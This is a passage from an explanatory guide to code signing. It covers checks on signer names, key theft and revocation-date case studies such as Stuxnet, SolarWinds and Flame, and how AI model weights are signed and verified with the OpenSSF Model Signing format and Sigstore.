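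Zhao and colleagues found that Sectigo, COMODO and WoSign issued a larger share of the abused certificates than of the legitimate ones. The opposite was true for Microsoft, which they thought might show that it was highly effective at preventing abuse. Their data end in 2024, before Fox Tempest's service is known to have started. They also found no significant link between certificate price and abuse among the ten largest CAs, although ten is too few to rule one out.

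### Comparing the signer with the expected maker

In most of the 2026 cases a recipient could have noticed the problem, because the publisher's name did not fit the product:

| File | Publisher in the certificate | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Fake Teams installer signed by Fox Tempest | Probably a stolen identity | Microsoft makes Teams, and the signer is someone else |
| MsTeams.exe from TrustConnect | TrustConnect Software PTY LTD | The same mismatch |
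| Malware signed with a certificate that DigiCert had approved for a customer | A genuine company | The company has no connection with the file |
| TrustConnect's own installer | TrustConnect Software PTY LTD | The name fits, but neither the company nor the product has any history |

To notice a mismatch, the recipient needs to know the expected name from a source other than the download page, the email that linked to it or the certificate itself. The best source is usually a copy of the program that she has used for some time. In PowerShell, the command `(Get-AuthenticodeSignature MarrowbySetup.exe).SignerCertificate | Format-List Subject, Issuer, NotBefore` prints the publisher, the CA and the start date of the certificate. She can run it on both the installer and the installed program and compare the results. An invoice, a licence or the publisher's documentation, if she reaches it through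 an old bookmark, can also supply the name. On a Mac she would compare Team IDs, and for a Sigstore release she would compare the workflow identity and issuer.

A change between releases is common and often harmless:

| Change since the last release | How to treat it |
|---|---|
| New certificate with the same publisher, country and CA | Usually a renewal. Certificates issued since March 2026 last 460 days at most, and some only three days. |
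| Same publisher, new CA | Often a change of supplier. Look for an announcement. |
| "Ltd" instead of "Limited", or different punctuation | Probably the same company. Check the country, and the registration number if it is an EV certificate. |
| A letter replaced by one that looks like it | Treat the file as fake. |
| A different publisher | Don't run the file until an independent source explains the change. |
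| No signature, though earlier releases had one | Don't run the file. Ask the publisher. |

A new certificate on an old product is a reason to look closer, and a new publisher name or certificate authority is a stronger reason. The publisher may have announced the change, as Notepad++ did on its website when it moved to a GlobalSign certificate.

Small variations in names need particular care because criminals use them on purpose. Kozák and colleagues found that over a third of the publisher names in the malware they studied had at least one near-duplicate, such as 'Ltd "Vet Faktor"' and 'LLC "VET FAKTOR"'. Zhao and colleagues give the example of "AppIe", in which a capital I replaces the lowercase L. Copying the name into a text editor and converting it to lowercase exposes this trick, because the result is "appie". Two companies in different countries can also have the same legal name,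 so the recipient should compare the country too.

The name check fails if a criminal signs a fake version of a company's product with that company's own certificate. An attacker who had collected a certificate meant for a DigiCert customer could have done this. The name, the country and perhaps the CA would match, and the only visible difference would be a new start date, which is also normal after a renewal. A recipient with a lot at stake could ask the publisher for the release's digest or the certificate's serial number.

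TrustConnect's own installer would pass the name check too, because the company in the certificate really was the maker. For a program she has never used, the recipient has to judge the maker's record. A two-week-old domain, no mention of the product by independent users and no earlier releases would count heavily against it, even with an EV certificate. A clean antivirus scan is also weak evidence that a new file is safe. Zhao and colleagues found that VirusTotal first detected malware signed under stolen identities an average of 25 days after signing, and malware signed under invented identities an average of 39 days after.

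The check can also raise a false alarm, because an honest publisher may trade under a name that differs from its legal one. Suppose a drawing program called Tarnsketch comes from a firm whose legal name is Oxley Digital Ltd. The Windows prompt for its installer shows "Oxley Digital Ltd", so a customer who expects "Tarnsketch" may think the file is fake. The firm could ask its CA to include the trade name in the certificate, but it doesn't have to.

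The customer should look for evidence that links the two names and that an attacker could not easily have planted. The name Oxley Digital may appear on her card statement, on an old invoice, in the terms of sale on the site where she bought the program, or in the signature on the version she already has. A line on the download page saying that Oxley Digital makes Tarnsketch is not good evidence, because an attacker could have written it. If she finds no link, she can write to the support address on her old invoice and wait for an answer before installing. Publishers could save their customers this trouble by printing the exact signer name in their documentation and on receipts, and by announcing any change before the first release that uses the new name.

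## Stolen keys, hijacked signing systems and revocation

Checking that the signer's name matches the expected publisher doesn't protect the recipient if an attacker can get that publisher's name onto a malicious file. The attacker can steal the publisher's signing key, change the program before the publisher signs it, or forge a certificate. The recipient can't detect any of this from the file, so she depends on somebody noticing the attack and on the certificate authority revoking the certificate properly.

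### Stolen keys

Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, was a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another) that sabotaged industrial equipment. The security firm Symantec thought its target was probably in Iran, perhaps a gas pipeline or a power plant. The worm installed drivers that hid its files, and the attackers signed the drivers with the keys of two Taiwanese hardware companies, Realtek and JMicron. Symantec gives this timeline:

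| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2009 | Date of the earliest known sample, which had no signed drivers |
| 25 January 2010 | The attackers sign a driver with Realtek's key |
| 17 June 2010 | The antivirus firm VirusBlokAda reports the worm |
| 16 July 2010 | VeriSign, the CA, revokes Realtek's certificate |
| 17 July 2010 | The security firm ESET finds a driver signed with JMicron's key |
| 22 July 2010 | VeriSign revokes JMicron's certificate |

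VeriSign revoked Realtek's certificate 172 days after the attackers first used it and 29 days after the first public report. Revoking JMicron's took only five days. F-Secure, another security firm, noted that JMicron's certificate would otherwise have been valid until July 2012.

It isn't clear how the attackers got the keys. The two companies had offices in the same science park in Hsinchu, and Symantec speculated that somebody might have entered both buildings and stolen them. *Stuxnet signed certificates frequently asked questions*, on Kaspersky's Securelist site, mentioned an insider or a data-stealing program such as Zeus as possibilities.

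Some keys are easier to steal. Trail of Bits notes that companies regularly put secrets, including code-signing keys, in the systems that store their source code. In *Certified Malware*, Kim and colleagues report that one publisher told them all its developers had access to the machines that held its keys.

Duqu, malware from 2011, also used a signed driver. An analysis on Broadcom's website says that one of Duqu's drivers had a valid signature under a certificate issued to a company in Taipei, and that the attackers had probably stolen the key. The CA revoked the certificate on 14 October 2011, almost ten months before it was due to expire.

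The 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues lists the 2022 theft of Nvidia's certificate among the best-known cases. Publishers are often unaware of the theft, and 78% of the stolen certificates in the study were still used to sign legitimate software afterwards. VirusTotal first flagged malware signed with stolen keys an average of 66 days after signing, much later than malware signed under stolen or invented identities. One likely reason is that antivirus products are slower to flag files from a publisher with a record of legitimate software.

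### Altered code under the publisher's own signature

An attacker doesn't need the key if he can get the publisher to sign his code. In 2020, attackers who had broken into SolarWinds, which makes network-management software, added a backdoor to its Orion product while the company's systems were building it. SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it to customers as a normal update. The bytes matched the signature, the key was SolarWinds's own, and SolarWinds was entitled to publish Orion. A customer could have answered the first four questions about the file correctly and still installed the backdoor.

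Security Affairs' *Malware signed with stolen Digital code-signing certificates continues to bypass security software* mentions a similar attack in which the attackers distributed a signed, tainted version of CCleaner, a popular tool for cleaning up Windows PCs. The TanStack and Red Hat attacks in 2026 used the same approach on open-source packages.

Malware can get into signed software without anyone targeting the publisher. Induc, a virus first found in 2009, infected computers that had Delphi, a tool for writing Windows programs. When an infected program ran, the virus looked for the files that Delphi uses to compile software and added its code to them. Every program the developer compiled afterwards contained the virus, and if the developer signed the program, the signature covered the virus too.

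Kim and colleagues found about 1,554 infected programs on 93,016 machines, 180 of which belonged to Delphi developers. They calculated that each developer's machine led to an average of about 517 infections, but they did not trace how the infection spread. Their data came only from Symantec customers who had agreed to share it, so the count probably missed some of the developers responsible. Still, the comparison shows how far a single infected developer can spread malware even if no signing key is stolen.

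### A forged certificate

The Flame malware, discovered in 2012, posed as a file from Windows Update. Its makers exploited a weakness in MD5 to forge a certificate that seemed to come from Microsoft, without stealing Microsoft's key or altering its code.

A CA signs the digest of a certificate, so its signature fits any other certificate with the same digest. Finding two inputs with the same digest is easier if the attacker can choose both, and with MD5 this had become practical. An attack of this type, called a chosen-prefix collision, works as follows:

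1. The attacker writes the start of two certificates, a harmless one that the CA will agree to sign and the one he really wants.
2. He computes extra data for each, so that both certificates have the same MD5 digest. He puts this data in places where verifiers will ignore it.
3. He gets the CA to sign the harmless certificate.
4. He copies the CA's signature onto the other certificate, where it verifies.

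The attacker has to do the second step before the CA signs, so he must predict everything the CA will write into the certificate, including its serial number and dates. If the CA puts a long random number in each certificate, he can't prepare a match in advance, even if the hash function is weak.

Zhao and colleagues consider this kind of attack largely impractical since Microsoft stopped accepting MD5 certificates in 2013. SHA-1, the next hash function in common use, has also weakened. In 2017 Google and the Dutch research institute CWI produced two different files with the same SHA-1 digest, and Trail of Bits has warned that governments and organised criminals could afford to attack SHA-1 as Flame attacked MD5. Modern systems use SHA-256, so the danger is mostly to old machines that still accept SHA-1 certificates.

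### How often each failure occurs

*Certified Malware* was the first systematic attempt to measure these failures on Windows. Kim and colleagues started with about 1.05 million files that had signature information and had triggered Symantec's antivirus software. They removed unwanted programs such as adware, files without a VirusTotal report, and files without a complete certificate chain, which left 153,853 files.

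They then counted a file as malware only if at least 20 antivirus engines flagged it and no more than 10% of the labels suggested that it was merely unwanted. This left 325 files, compared with 587 at a threshold of 10 engines and 1,136 at a threshold of 5. They chose the strict threshold so that they could examine every file by hand.

Of the 325 files, 189 had correct signatures, made with 111 different certificates. To determine what had gone wrong with each certificate, the researchers looked at what else it had signed. If it had also signed honest software, they concluded that the owner had lost control of the key or of a developer's machine. If it had signed only malware, they concluded that a criminal had obtained it from the CA. They checked the names in company directories to separate stolen identities from shell companies. The results were:

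| Who failed | What happened | Certificates | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | A thief obtained the key | 72 | 64.9% |
| Publisher | Induc infected a developer's machine | 3 | 2.7% |
| CA | It issued the certificate under a stolen identity | 22 | 19.8% |
| CA | It issued the certificate to a shell company | 5 | 4.5% |
| Unknown | | 9 | 8.1% |

If the researchers missed a publisher's legitimate files, they would mistake a stolen key for a certificate obtained by fraud. They would also mistake a criminal for a victim of theft if he had signed a few harmless programs with his own certificate. To test their results, they wrote to 23 of the publishers whose keys they thought had been stolen. All eight that replied confirmed that they had used the certificates for their own software. Five of them hadn't known about the abuse. Two claimed that the malware detections were false alarms, but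 the researchers checked the files again and rejected the claim.

The answers support the classification, but only for a few cases. The sample is also small, and most of its malware dates from before 2015. The research into the certificate market described in the previous section suggests that criminals had mostly switched to buying certificates by 2017, so the study's proportions describe the period of Stuxnet better than the present.

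The other 136 files had invalid signatures. In 101 cases, almost a third of the 325 files, the signature didn't match the file's digest, usually because somebody had copied it from another program. Windows detects the mismatch, but the researchers found that antivirus products often did not. They made ten new files by attaching two copied signatures, one at a time, to each of five ransomware samples. Thirty-four antivirus products that had recognised the originals missed at least one of the altered files, and three products missed eight of the ten. The copied signatures were no evidence of who had made the files, but they helped the malware because the products looked for a signature without verifying it properly.

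### Timestamps and revocation dates

A trusted timestamp comes from a timestamp authority, often run by a CA. After signing, the publisher's signing tool sends the authority a digest. The authority adds the current time, signs the two together and returns the result, which the tool puts into the file. The authority doesn't see the program or vouch for it.

Without timestamps, publishers would have to sign every program again when their certificates expired. The signing computer can't prove the time by itself, because anyone can change its clock. A timestamp also prevents a thief from backdating malware to when the certificate was still valid.

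But timestamps also keep signatures on malware valid after the certificate expires, so once a thief has signed and timestamped a file, only revocation can invalidate the signature. CAs therefore have to provide revocation information for code-signing certificates long after they expire, which they don't have to do for website certificates.

A CA that revokes a certificate chooses a revocation date, which can be earlier than the day it acts. Windows rejects files timestamped after that date and still accepts files timestamped earlier. It also rejects files without a timestamp, because nothing proves they were signed before the revocation date.

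Suppose that Marrowby Software gets a certificate on 1 January. A thief steals its key on 1 March and signs malware with it on 1 April. Marrowby signs honest releases on 1 February and 1 May, and it discovers the theft on 1 June. All three files have trusted timestamps. The result depends on the revocation date:

| Revocation date | Release of 1 February | Malware of 1 April | Release of 1 May |
|---|---|---|---|
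| 1 June, when Marrowby noticed | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| 1 March, when the thief got the key | Valid | Rejected | Rejected |
| 1 January, when the CA issued the certificate | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

If the CA chooses 1 June as the revocation date, the thief can't sign anything new, but the malware he has already signed stays valid indefinitely. If it chooses 1 March, it invalidates the malware but also the May release, which Marrowby has to sign again with a new key. If it chooses 1 January, it also invalidates the February release, which was never in danger.

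The best revocation date is the date of the theft, but usually nobody knows it. The CA may know only that the earliest malware found so far dates from 1 April. If it chooses that date, it blocks that file but misses any undiscovered malware that the thief signed in March. If the CA is unsure of the date, it is safer to revoke from the day it issued the certificate. The publisher has a reason to argue for a later date, because customers complain when legitimate releases fail the check, while the malware mostly harms other people.

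Whichever date the CA chooses, users are unprotected until it publishes the revocation. If Marrowby's CA publishes it on 5 June, the malware will have passed every check for more than two months.

Before VeriSign revoked the Realtek certificate used to sign Stuxnet, Securelist wrote that revoking such a large company's certificate wasn't feasible because an enormous amount of its software would become unusable. According to Kim and colleagues, the revocation took effect from the date the attackers signed the malware, so it also invalidated legitimate files that Realtek had signed after that date, but not earlier ones.

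Securelist wrote in July 2010 that the revocation would not affect drivers that were already signed, and that Stuxnet's driver would still load without any warning. This and the later account may both be right, though they seem to conflict. A backdated revocation makes the signature fail when somebody checks it against the CA's records, but the driver can still load if Windows doesn't check those records when it loads drivers.

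### Delays and wrong dates

Revocation works only if somebody finds the malware, the CA acts quickly and chooses a suitable revocation date, and users' computers receive the revocation. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018) measured each of these steps in *The Broken Shield*. They collected 145,582 code-signing certificates and checked the CAs' public revocation lists every day from April to September 2017. The CAs revoked 2,617 certificates in that period.

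To estimate how many abused certificates nobody had found, the researchers used a method that biologists use to count wild animals. Suppose a biologist catches 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. Later she catches 80, and 20 of them have marks. A quarter of the second catch was marked, so the 100 marked fish are probably about a quarter of the population, which makes the total about 400. The researchers treated the certificates that Symantec had seen on malware as the first catch and those that VirusTotal had seen as the second.

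They estimated that between 1,004 and 1,786 certificates that had signed malware were still unrevoked, depending on the week, on average 2.74 times as many as Symantec and VirusTotal had found between them. The true number was probably higher, because security firms share malware samples. Sharing makes the two sources overlap more than independent sources would, which lowers the estimate.

The researchers measured the delay for 254 revoked certificates, from the day somebody first submitted a signed sample to VirusTotal to the day the revocation appeared in the CA's list. The median was 38 days, but a minority of very slow cases raised the average to 171.4. The longest delay was 1,553 days, over four years. The industry's rules at the time gave CAs seven days to revoke a certificate after learning of such abuse, unless the owner had good grounds for a delay.

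These figures measure how long users were exposed after the evidence became available. They don't prove that the CAs broke that rule, because a sample can be on VirusTotal for months before anyone tells the CA. They leave out certificates that no CA ever revoked. *Certified Malware*, which included them, estimated that about 80% of abused certificates were still unrevoked 5.6 years after they were first used to sign malware.

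The 2018 study found that CAs had set some revocation dates too late. Of 891 certificates with a revocation date after the day of issue, 45 had a date later than the first known malware signed with them, so the signatures on 250 malicious files stayed valid. (The study's summary has higher figures, 62 certificates and 402 files, with no explanation for the difference.) The dates were between one and 1,019 days late. Some CAs chose dates after the certificate had expired. Such a revocation has no effect on timestamped files, because signatures made after expiry are already invalid.

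The newer data from Zhao and colleagues show a higher error rate. Of 1,354 revoked certificates that had signed timestamped malware, 322 (24%) had a revocation date that was too late, which left 2,792 malicious files valid. The two studies' rates aren't directly comparable, because the 2018 sample included certificates that CAs had revoked for other reasons.

Choosing a revocation date is harder than the 24% error rate suggests. For 941 of the 1,354 certificates, the CA revoked from the start of validity, so the date couldn't be too late. For the other 413, the CA tried to pick a later date and got it wrong for 322, or 78%. Zhao and colleagues counted a file as malicious if as few as three antivirus engines flagged it, so some of these apparent errors may be honest files flagged by mistake. Even so, a CA that tries to keep a publisher's earlier releases valid seems likely to leave some malware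 valid as well.

This suggests that CAs should revoke from the day of issue unless they have good evidence of when the theft occurred. This is easy when a criminal obtained the certificate by fraud, because there is no legitimate software whose signatures need to stay valid. CAs already did this in more than 96% of the cases that Zhao and colleagues attributed to stolen or invented identities. It is much harder when the victim is a company like Realtek, whose software is on millions of computers.

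### Clients that accept what they cannot check

A computer can check for revocations in two ways. It can download a certificate revocation list (CRL), which names the certificates a CA has revoked, or it can query the CA's server about a single certificate through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). The certificate contains the addresses for these checks. The CA signs both the list and the server's response, so an attacker who controls the network can't forge either.

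An attacker can prevent a computer from getting an answer when it checks whether a certificate has been revoked. Under industry rules, the computer should then treat the program as unsigned. Kim and colleagues found in 2018 that Windows 7 and Windows 10 usually accepted the program instead, an approach called soft-fail. Soft-fail is reasonable because many computers are sometimes offline, and a strict rule would produce warnings about legitimate software whenever a certificate authority's server had a fault. But it also makes a permanently closed server look the same as one that is briefly unavailable, so nobody complains about the closure.

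The 2018 study found several ways in which this allowed malware through:

- **No address.** 788 certificates had neither a CRL address nor an OCSP address. Most were Thawte's and dated from before 2003, but a Chinese CA issued one to Huawei in 2014. Windows showed files signed with such certificates as trusted.
- **Dead servers.** Thirteen lists were unavailable throughout the study. One was at a domain that the owner had let lapse and that anybody could have bought. The researchers feared that a buyer could revoke all the certificates or none. The second is more plausible, because the buyer couldn't sign a new list without the CA's key.
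- **Vanishing entries.** CAs added 278 certificates to their lists and later removed them. One CA admitted that its system deleted entries when certificates expired, which is correct for websites but wrong for code. It fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.
- **Contradictory answers.** For 19 certificates, the CRL said "revoked" and the OCSP server said "valid". Windows asked the OCSP server first and looked no further, so it showed the malware as valid.

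Even when Windows learns of a revocation, it doesn't necessarily stop the program. In the 2018 tests, it treated the file as unsigned and showed the publisher as unknown. A user accustomed to clicking through such warnings can still run the file.

### Abused certificates that stay valid

Revocation has not become more common since these studies. CAs had revoked 2,072 (17.6%) of the 11,797 certificates from recognised CAs that Zhao and colleagues found on malware. *Certified Malware* reported 27 of 111 (24.3%), but its small sample makes the comparison weak. Most of the revoked certificates in the newer study dated from recent years, especially after 2019, which suggests that CAs now respond better to new cases, but they had done little about old ones. One certificate from July 2013, used to sign 2,089 malicious files, had still not been revoked. At the time of the study, 91,346 of the malicious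 files still passed Microsoft's signtool with revocation checking included.

Some of those certificates can no longer be revoked. A CA normally issues them through an intermediate certificate, which has its own key, and Windows looks for a revocation list signed by the same intermediate certificate. Some CAs follow rules that require them to destroy that key when the intermediate certificate expires, and after that they can't sign a list that Windows will accept. The signatures on the timestamped malware stay valid after the intermediate expires, because they were made while the whole chain was valid.

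Zhao and colleagues call these "ghost certificates" and found that 3,789 of the 9,725 unrevoked certificates (39%) met the conditions. For most of them the intermediate certificate had expired, and for 411 the CA had closed. The researchers reported an abused certificate to one large CA, which confirmed that it couldn't revoke the certificate because the intermediate had expired. Another ghost certificate had been used to sign malware linked to the hacking group APT27. Windows blocked that file but still accepted other malware signed with the same certificate.

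The number of ghost certificates will grow as more intermediates expire. CAs could limit this by checking for abuse before an intermediate expires, while they can still revoke the certificates it issued. For existing ghosts, the practical remedy is for Microsoft or antivirus firms to block the certificates or files directly, which doesn't require the CA's signature.

Revoking one certificate doesn't stop its holder from getting another. In one case, after the CA Sectigo revoked an attacker's first two certificates, the attacker obtained 16 more under false identities. Sectigo eventually revoked only seven of the 16. The rules require CAs to refuse known abusers, but the attacker varied the names slightly. Zhao and colleagues found 315 groups of related certificates in which CAs had revoked some and left others active.

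### Hardware keys, short certificates and logs

Since revocation is slow and often incomplete, publishers and CAs also try to make keys harder to steal and limit what a thief can do with one. Each remedy works against some of the attacks and not others:

| Remedy | Against a stolen key | Against altered code | Against a forged certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key in a hardware device | A thief can't copy the key, but an intruder may be able to use the device | No help | No help |
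| Very short certificates | The thief has only days to sign | No help, because the publisher is signing as usual | No help, because the forger chooses the dates |
| New key at each renewal | A copied key becomes useless at the next renewal | No help | No help |
| Public log of signatures | The publisher can spot signatures she didn't make | The entry looks normal | Verifiers can reject a certificate that isn't in the log |
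| Revocation | Works from the chosen date, once somebody notices | Also breaks honest releases signed after the chosen date | The CA has no record of the certificate |

If Marrowby had kept its key in a hardware device, as the rules now require, the intruder of 1 March couldn't have stolen the key. He could have used the device to sign his malware while he was inside Marrowby's network, but not after Marrowby removed him. Requiring a person to approve each signature would make this harder, although SolarWinds staff would have approved the altered update because they believed it was theirs.

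Short-lived certificates make it much easier to choose a revocation date. Suppose Marrowby had used a service that issues a new key and a new three-day certificate for each release, and the thief had stolen a key whose certificate was valid from 28 February to 3 March. Windows would reject the malware he signed on 1 April, with or without a timestamp, because the certificate had expired. If he signed something on 2 March, the CA could revoke that certificate from its day of issue without affecting Marrowby's releases of 1 February and 1 May, which used other certificates. Sigstore goes further and issues certificates that last ten minutes. Short-lived certificates don't help if the attacker can keep getting new ones, as Fox Tempest did.

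A new certificate helps only if it comes with a new key. Publishers include their certificate in every file they sign, so if a publisher reuses the stolen key, the thief can copy the new certificate from the next release and continue signing. Zhao and colleagues found 56 keys on abused certificates that the holders had carried over at renewal. Kim and colleagues cite research on Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used web encryption software, which found that 14% of the website certificates revoked because of it had their keys reused.

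Publishers could learn of thefts sooner from logs of what their keys sign. In 2017 Kim and colleagues proposed that signing tools record what they sign, when, and from which internet address, and report this to the certificate's owner. This wouldn't catch a thief with a copy of the key, because he could use a tool that doesn't report. It would work with a key kept in hardware, because every signature has to go through the device. They also proposed a public log of program digests and certificates that others could check, and Zhao and colleagues now recommend logs like Sigstore's Rekor. For such a log to catch a thief, Windows would have to reject signatures that aren't in it. It doesn't currently do this, so Authenticode publishers have no equivalent of Rekor to monitor.

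When a publisher's own build produces altered code, the publisher's most important task is to withdraw the bad release. Revoking the certificate alone is a crude way to do this because it may break good releases and leaves the attacker inside the build system. Apple can block a single notarized build, which suits this case better. On Windows, antivirus firms can block the file by its digest.

### Replacing a key

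A publisher who replaces a signing key, a process called key rotation, has to move users to the new key so that they no longer depend on the old one. She first generates a new key pair and gets a certificate for it. She then signs the current releases again with the new key and tells users which signer to expect. Finally, she asks the certificate authority to revoke the old certificate, with a revocation date no later than the theft.

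The order of revoking the old certificate and switching to a new key matters because some software accepts updates automatically only if they have the same certificate as the installed version. Such a program will reject the first release signed with the new key unless the publisher first releases one last update under the old key that tells the program to accept the new one. After a theft, though, the thief can also sign updates with the old key, so a long changeover gives him more time. If the publisher revokes the old certificate immediately, users with an older version may have to download the new one by hand. Immediate revocation is safer if the thief is already distributing malware and the publisher can reach users another way, such as through its website.

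After Stuxnet, Realtek and JMicron received new certificates for their future drivers, according to Securelist. Their customers didn't have to do anything, so the change did not remove the malware from infected machines.

When Notepad++ moved to its GlobalSign certificate in 2025, users who had installed its old root certificate had to install the newly signed release and then remove the root themselves, because Windows would not remove it for them. The new release would work just as well if they left the old root installed.

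## Signing and checking model weights

An AI model arrives as a folder of files, whereas an installer is usually a single file. The largest files hold the weights, the numbers that training produced. A configuration file specifies how the software assembles the weights into a working network, and a tokenizer file determines how the software splits text into the numbered pieces the network takes in. Some releases also include scripts, training logs or documentation.

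A model's files only work as a set. If piece number 512 stands for "yes" in one tokenizer and "no" in another, weights paired with the wrong tokenizer will misread prompts. A publisher could sign each file separately, but Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that users could then mix signed files from different releases. Every file would pass, although the publisher never released that combination. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), adds that recipients would have to fetch and check many signatures for one model.

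The publisher could instead pack everything into one archive and sign that. But then a recipient who needs only a few of the files has to download and hash the whole archive, and a one-line change to the configuration means hashing it all again. A hash function can read a file a little at a time, so checking one signature over everything doesn't require loading the whole model into memory, contrary to what Red Hat says.

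Publishers usually list a model's files and their digests in a manifest, then sign the manifest once. Apple's codesign treats the files inside a Mac app in much the same way. For models, the common format is the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) specification. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) announced it in June 2025 as a standard for models of any size and file format.

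### From digests to a signature file

The format has five layers, each wrapped around the one before:

1. **Digests.** The signing tool computes a SHA-256 digest of each file. The publisher can choose a different hash function, BLAKE2 or BLAKE3, or have the tool split large files into pieces called shards and compute a digest for each.
2. **Manifest.** The tool lists each file's path next to its digest and puts the list into a fixed form, so that the same files always give the same bytes to sign.
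3. **Statement.** The manifest goes into an in-toto statement, a standard form for claims about files. A statement has a subject, which identifies what the claim is about, and a predicate, which holds the claim itself.
4. **Envelope.** The signer signs the statement, and the tool puts statement and signature together in a Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE). The publisher therefore has one file to distribute instead of two.
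5. **Bundle.** The tool adds what a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a certificate, and saves everything as a Sigstore bundle, the same kind of file that Cosign produces for a software release.

Descriptions of the statement differ on what its subjects are. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the guide to the main tool, identifies them as the pairs of paths and digests. *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, a proposal by ralphbean, a developer on the project, describes a single subject, the root digest for the whole model. This digest is computed over all the others, so other documents can refer to the model by one value. Under either description, a change to any listed file changes what the signature has to match.

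The bundle is a separate file, called model.sig by default, which the publisher puts beside the model. CoSAI explains that storing the signature inside the weights would require changes to every model format, and new formats keep appearing. A separate file also lets recipients read the manifest's list of files before downloading a hundred gigabytes. The statement is in base64, a plain-text encoding that any computer can reverse.

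CoSAI considered other formats, including PKCS#7, the standard Microsoft based Authenticode's signatures on. It judged PKCS#7 better suited to complex systems that need more features, but found that its signatures are large and slow to process.

### Who signed it

OMS standardises how to list and sign the files but leaves the publisher to decide how to prove her identity. She has four options:

| Option | What the recipient has to supply | What a valid signature shows |
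|---|---|---|
| Keyless signing through Sigstore | The expected account or workflow, and the login service that confirms it | Someone who controlled that account or workflow signed the model at the logged time |
| Bare key | The publisher's public key | The holder of the matching signing key signed the model |
| Self-signed certificate | The publisher's certificate | The holder of that certificate's key signed the model, and wrote the name in the certificate herself |
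| Certificate from a company's own CA or a public one | The root certificate | A CA that the recipient has chosen to accept vouches for the signer's name |

With a bare key or a self-signed certificate, the recipient must already know whose key it is, because a copy of the key inside model.sig could be an attacker's. A self-signed certificate proves no more than a bare key, though it looks more official, and Red Hat warns that many organisations' security policies discourage its use.

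A company CA suits models that stay inside the company, where staff computers may already trust its root certificate. For a public release, the company would have to distribute that certificate securely to outside users, a problem commercial CAs and Sigstore are meant to solve.

The project recommends keyless signing by default. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* proposes that the training workflow itself should sign the model, and notes that a company watching the log could spot a rogue insider releasing a model in its name. CoSAI favours short-lived certificates because signing keys can leak. Its example, SolarWinds, is a poor one because the company signed the altered update itself.

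The other options exist because many companies haven't adopted Sigstore. Since version 1.1, the tool has also supported signing with a key that stays inside a hardware device, but this doesn't change what the signature shows about the key's holder.

The tool has a default method for signing but none for checking. The recipient must name the identity, key or certificate she expects, so she cannot use the loosest Cosign policy, which accepts a signature from anybody.

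### A three-file model

Suppose that Marrowby Software, the invented firm, releases a small model that summarises notes. The folder, marrowby-summary, holds three files:

| File | Size | Start of its digest |
|---|---|---|
| config.json | 1 KB | 5e1c |
| model.safetensors | 4 GB | a93f |
| tokenizer.json | 2 MB | 70b2 |

An employee runs `model_signing sign marrowby-summary` and logs in through Google as releases@marrowby.example. The tool computes the three digests and builds the statement. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, issues a certificate for that email address. The tool then signs the statement, records the signature in the Rekor transparency log, and writes model.sig.

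A recipient downloads the folder and model.sig and runs this command, with the address of Google's login service in place of PROVIDER:

`model_signing verify marrowby-summary --signature model.sig --identity releases@marrowby.example --identity_provider PROVIDER`

The tool first checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry, and confirms that the certificate names the identity she gave. It then computes the digests of the files on her disk, builds a second manifest and compares it with the signed one. If they match, it prints "Verification succeeded".

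If someone changes the model after signing, the check fails at one stage or the other:

| Change | What the tool finds |
|---|---|
| One byte of model.safetensors flips | That file's digest no longer begins with a93f |
| Someone adds helper.py | The folder has a file that the signed manifest doesn't list |
| Someone swaps in the tokenizer from Marrowby's previous release | The digest of tokenizer.json differs, although the old tokenizer is a genuine Marrowby file |
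| Someone deletes config.json | The signed manifest lists a file that the folder lacks |
| An attacker swaps the tokenizer and writes its digest into model.sig | The signature no longer fits the statement |
| An attacker swaps the tokenizer and signs the folder again from his own account | The signature is valid, but the certificate names somebody else |

When Red Hat deleted config.json from one of IBM's Granite models, the tool reported "Verification failed with error: Signature mismatch". The signature was still valid, but the folder no longer matched the signed list, so the wording is confusing. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, since version 1.1.0 the error has also described what caused the mismatch, so the recipient can find the affected file.

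A mismatch can come from an incomplete download rather than an attack. IBM tells users of its Granite models to confirm, before checking, that they fetched the weight files with Git LFS, an add-on that stores large files separately from the rest of a code repository. Without it, a download can contain small placeholder files instead of the weights. A recipient whose check fails should first download the model again and compare file sizes.

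Partial downloads also fail the check. A model hub, a website that distributes models, may offer the same weights in several formats, and a user needs only one. CoSAI lists the ability to check only the files in use as an advantage of the manifest. The format allows this because each file has its own digest, but the tool's standard command compares the whole folder with the whole manifest, as Red Hat's missing file showed.

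If the folder contains extra files, the recipient can pass `--ignore_unsigned_files` so that the check ignores them. This is useful if she keeps her own notes beside the model. But if an attacker adds helper.py and the software that loads the model runs it, his code runs on her machine even though the check succeeded. An unsigned weight file poses the same risk if it is in pickle, a Python format that can run code when a program opens it. The option is safe only when the loading software opens only files listed in the manifest.

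Version 1.0 of the tool had a worse fault. The command could report a failure, then print that verification had passed and exit with a success code. A script that relied on the exit code would have accepted an altered model. Sigstore fixed the fault in 1.0.1, but a check automated in April 2025 may still have it if the tool has not been updated since.

### Files that the signature leaves out

The signature may not cover everything in the folder. By default, the tool skips four top-level paths, which Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* lists as `.git/`, `.gitattributes`, `.github/` and `.gitignore`. They belong to Git, the system most projects use to store code and its history, and don't affect how the model behaves.

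The files that the check ignores aren't always harmless. The `.git` folder can hold scripts that run when the user runs a Git command. Git doesn't copy those scripts when someone clones a repository, but a model that arrives as a ZIP archive could include an attacker's script in its `.git` folder and still pass the check. A recipient who doesn't need the folder should delete it.

The publisher can also choose other paths to leave out of the signature. Sigstore's example leaves out README.md, which on many hubs holds the model card, a description of the model's purpose and test results. If Marrowby did this, someone could rewrite the card's claims without breaking the signature. Since version 1.1.0, the signature has recorded which paths the signer left out, and the tool can skip them automatically on the recipient's machine. The recipient then doesn't have to type them, but she should read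 the list before trusting anything on it.

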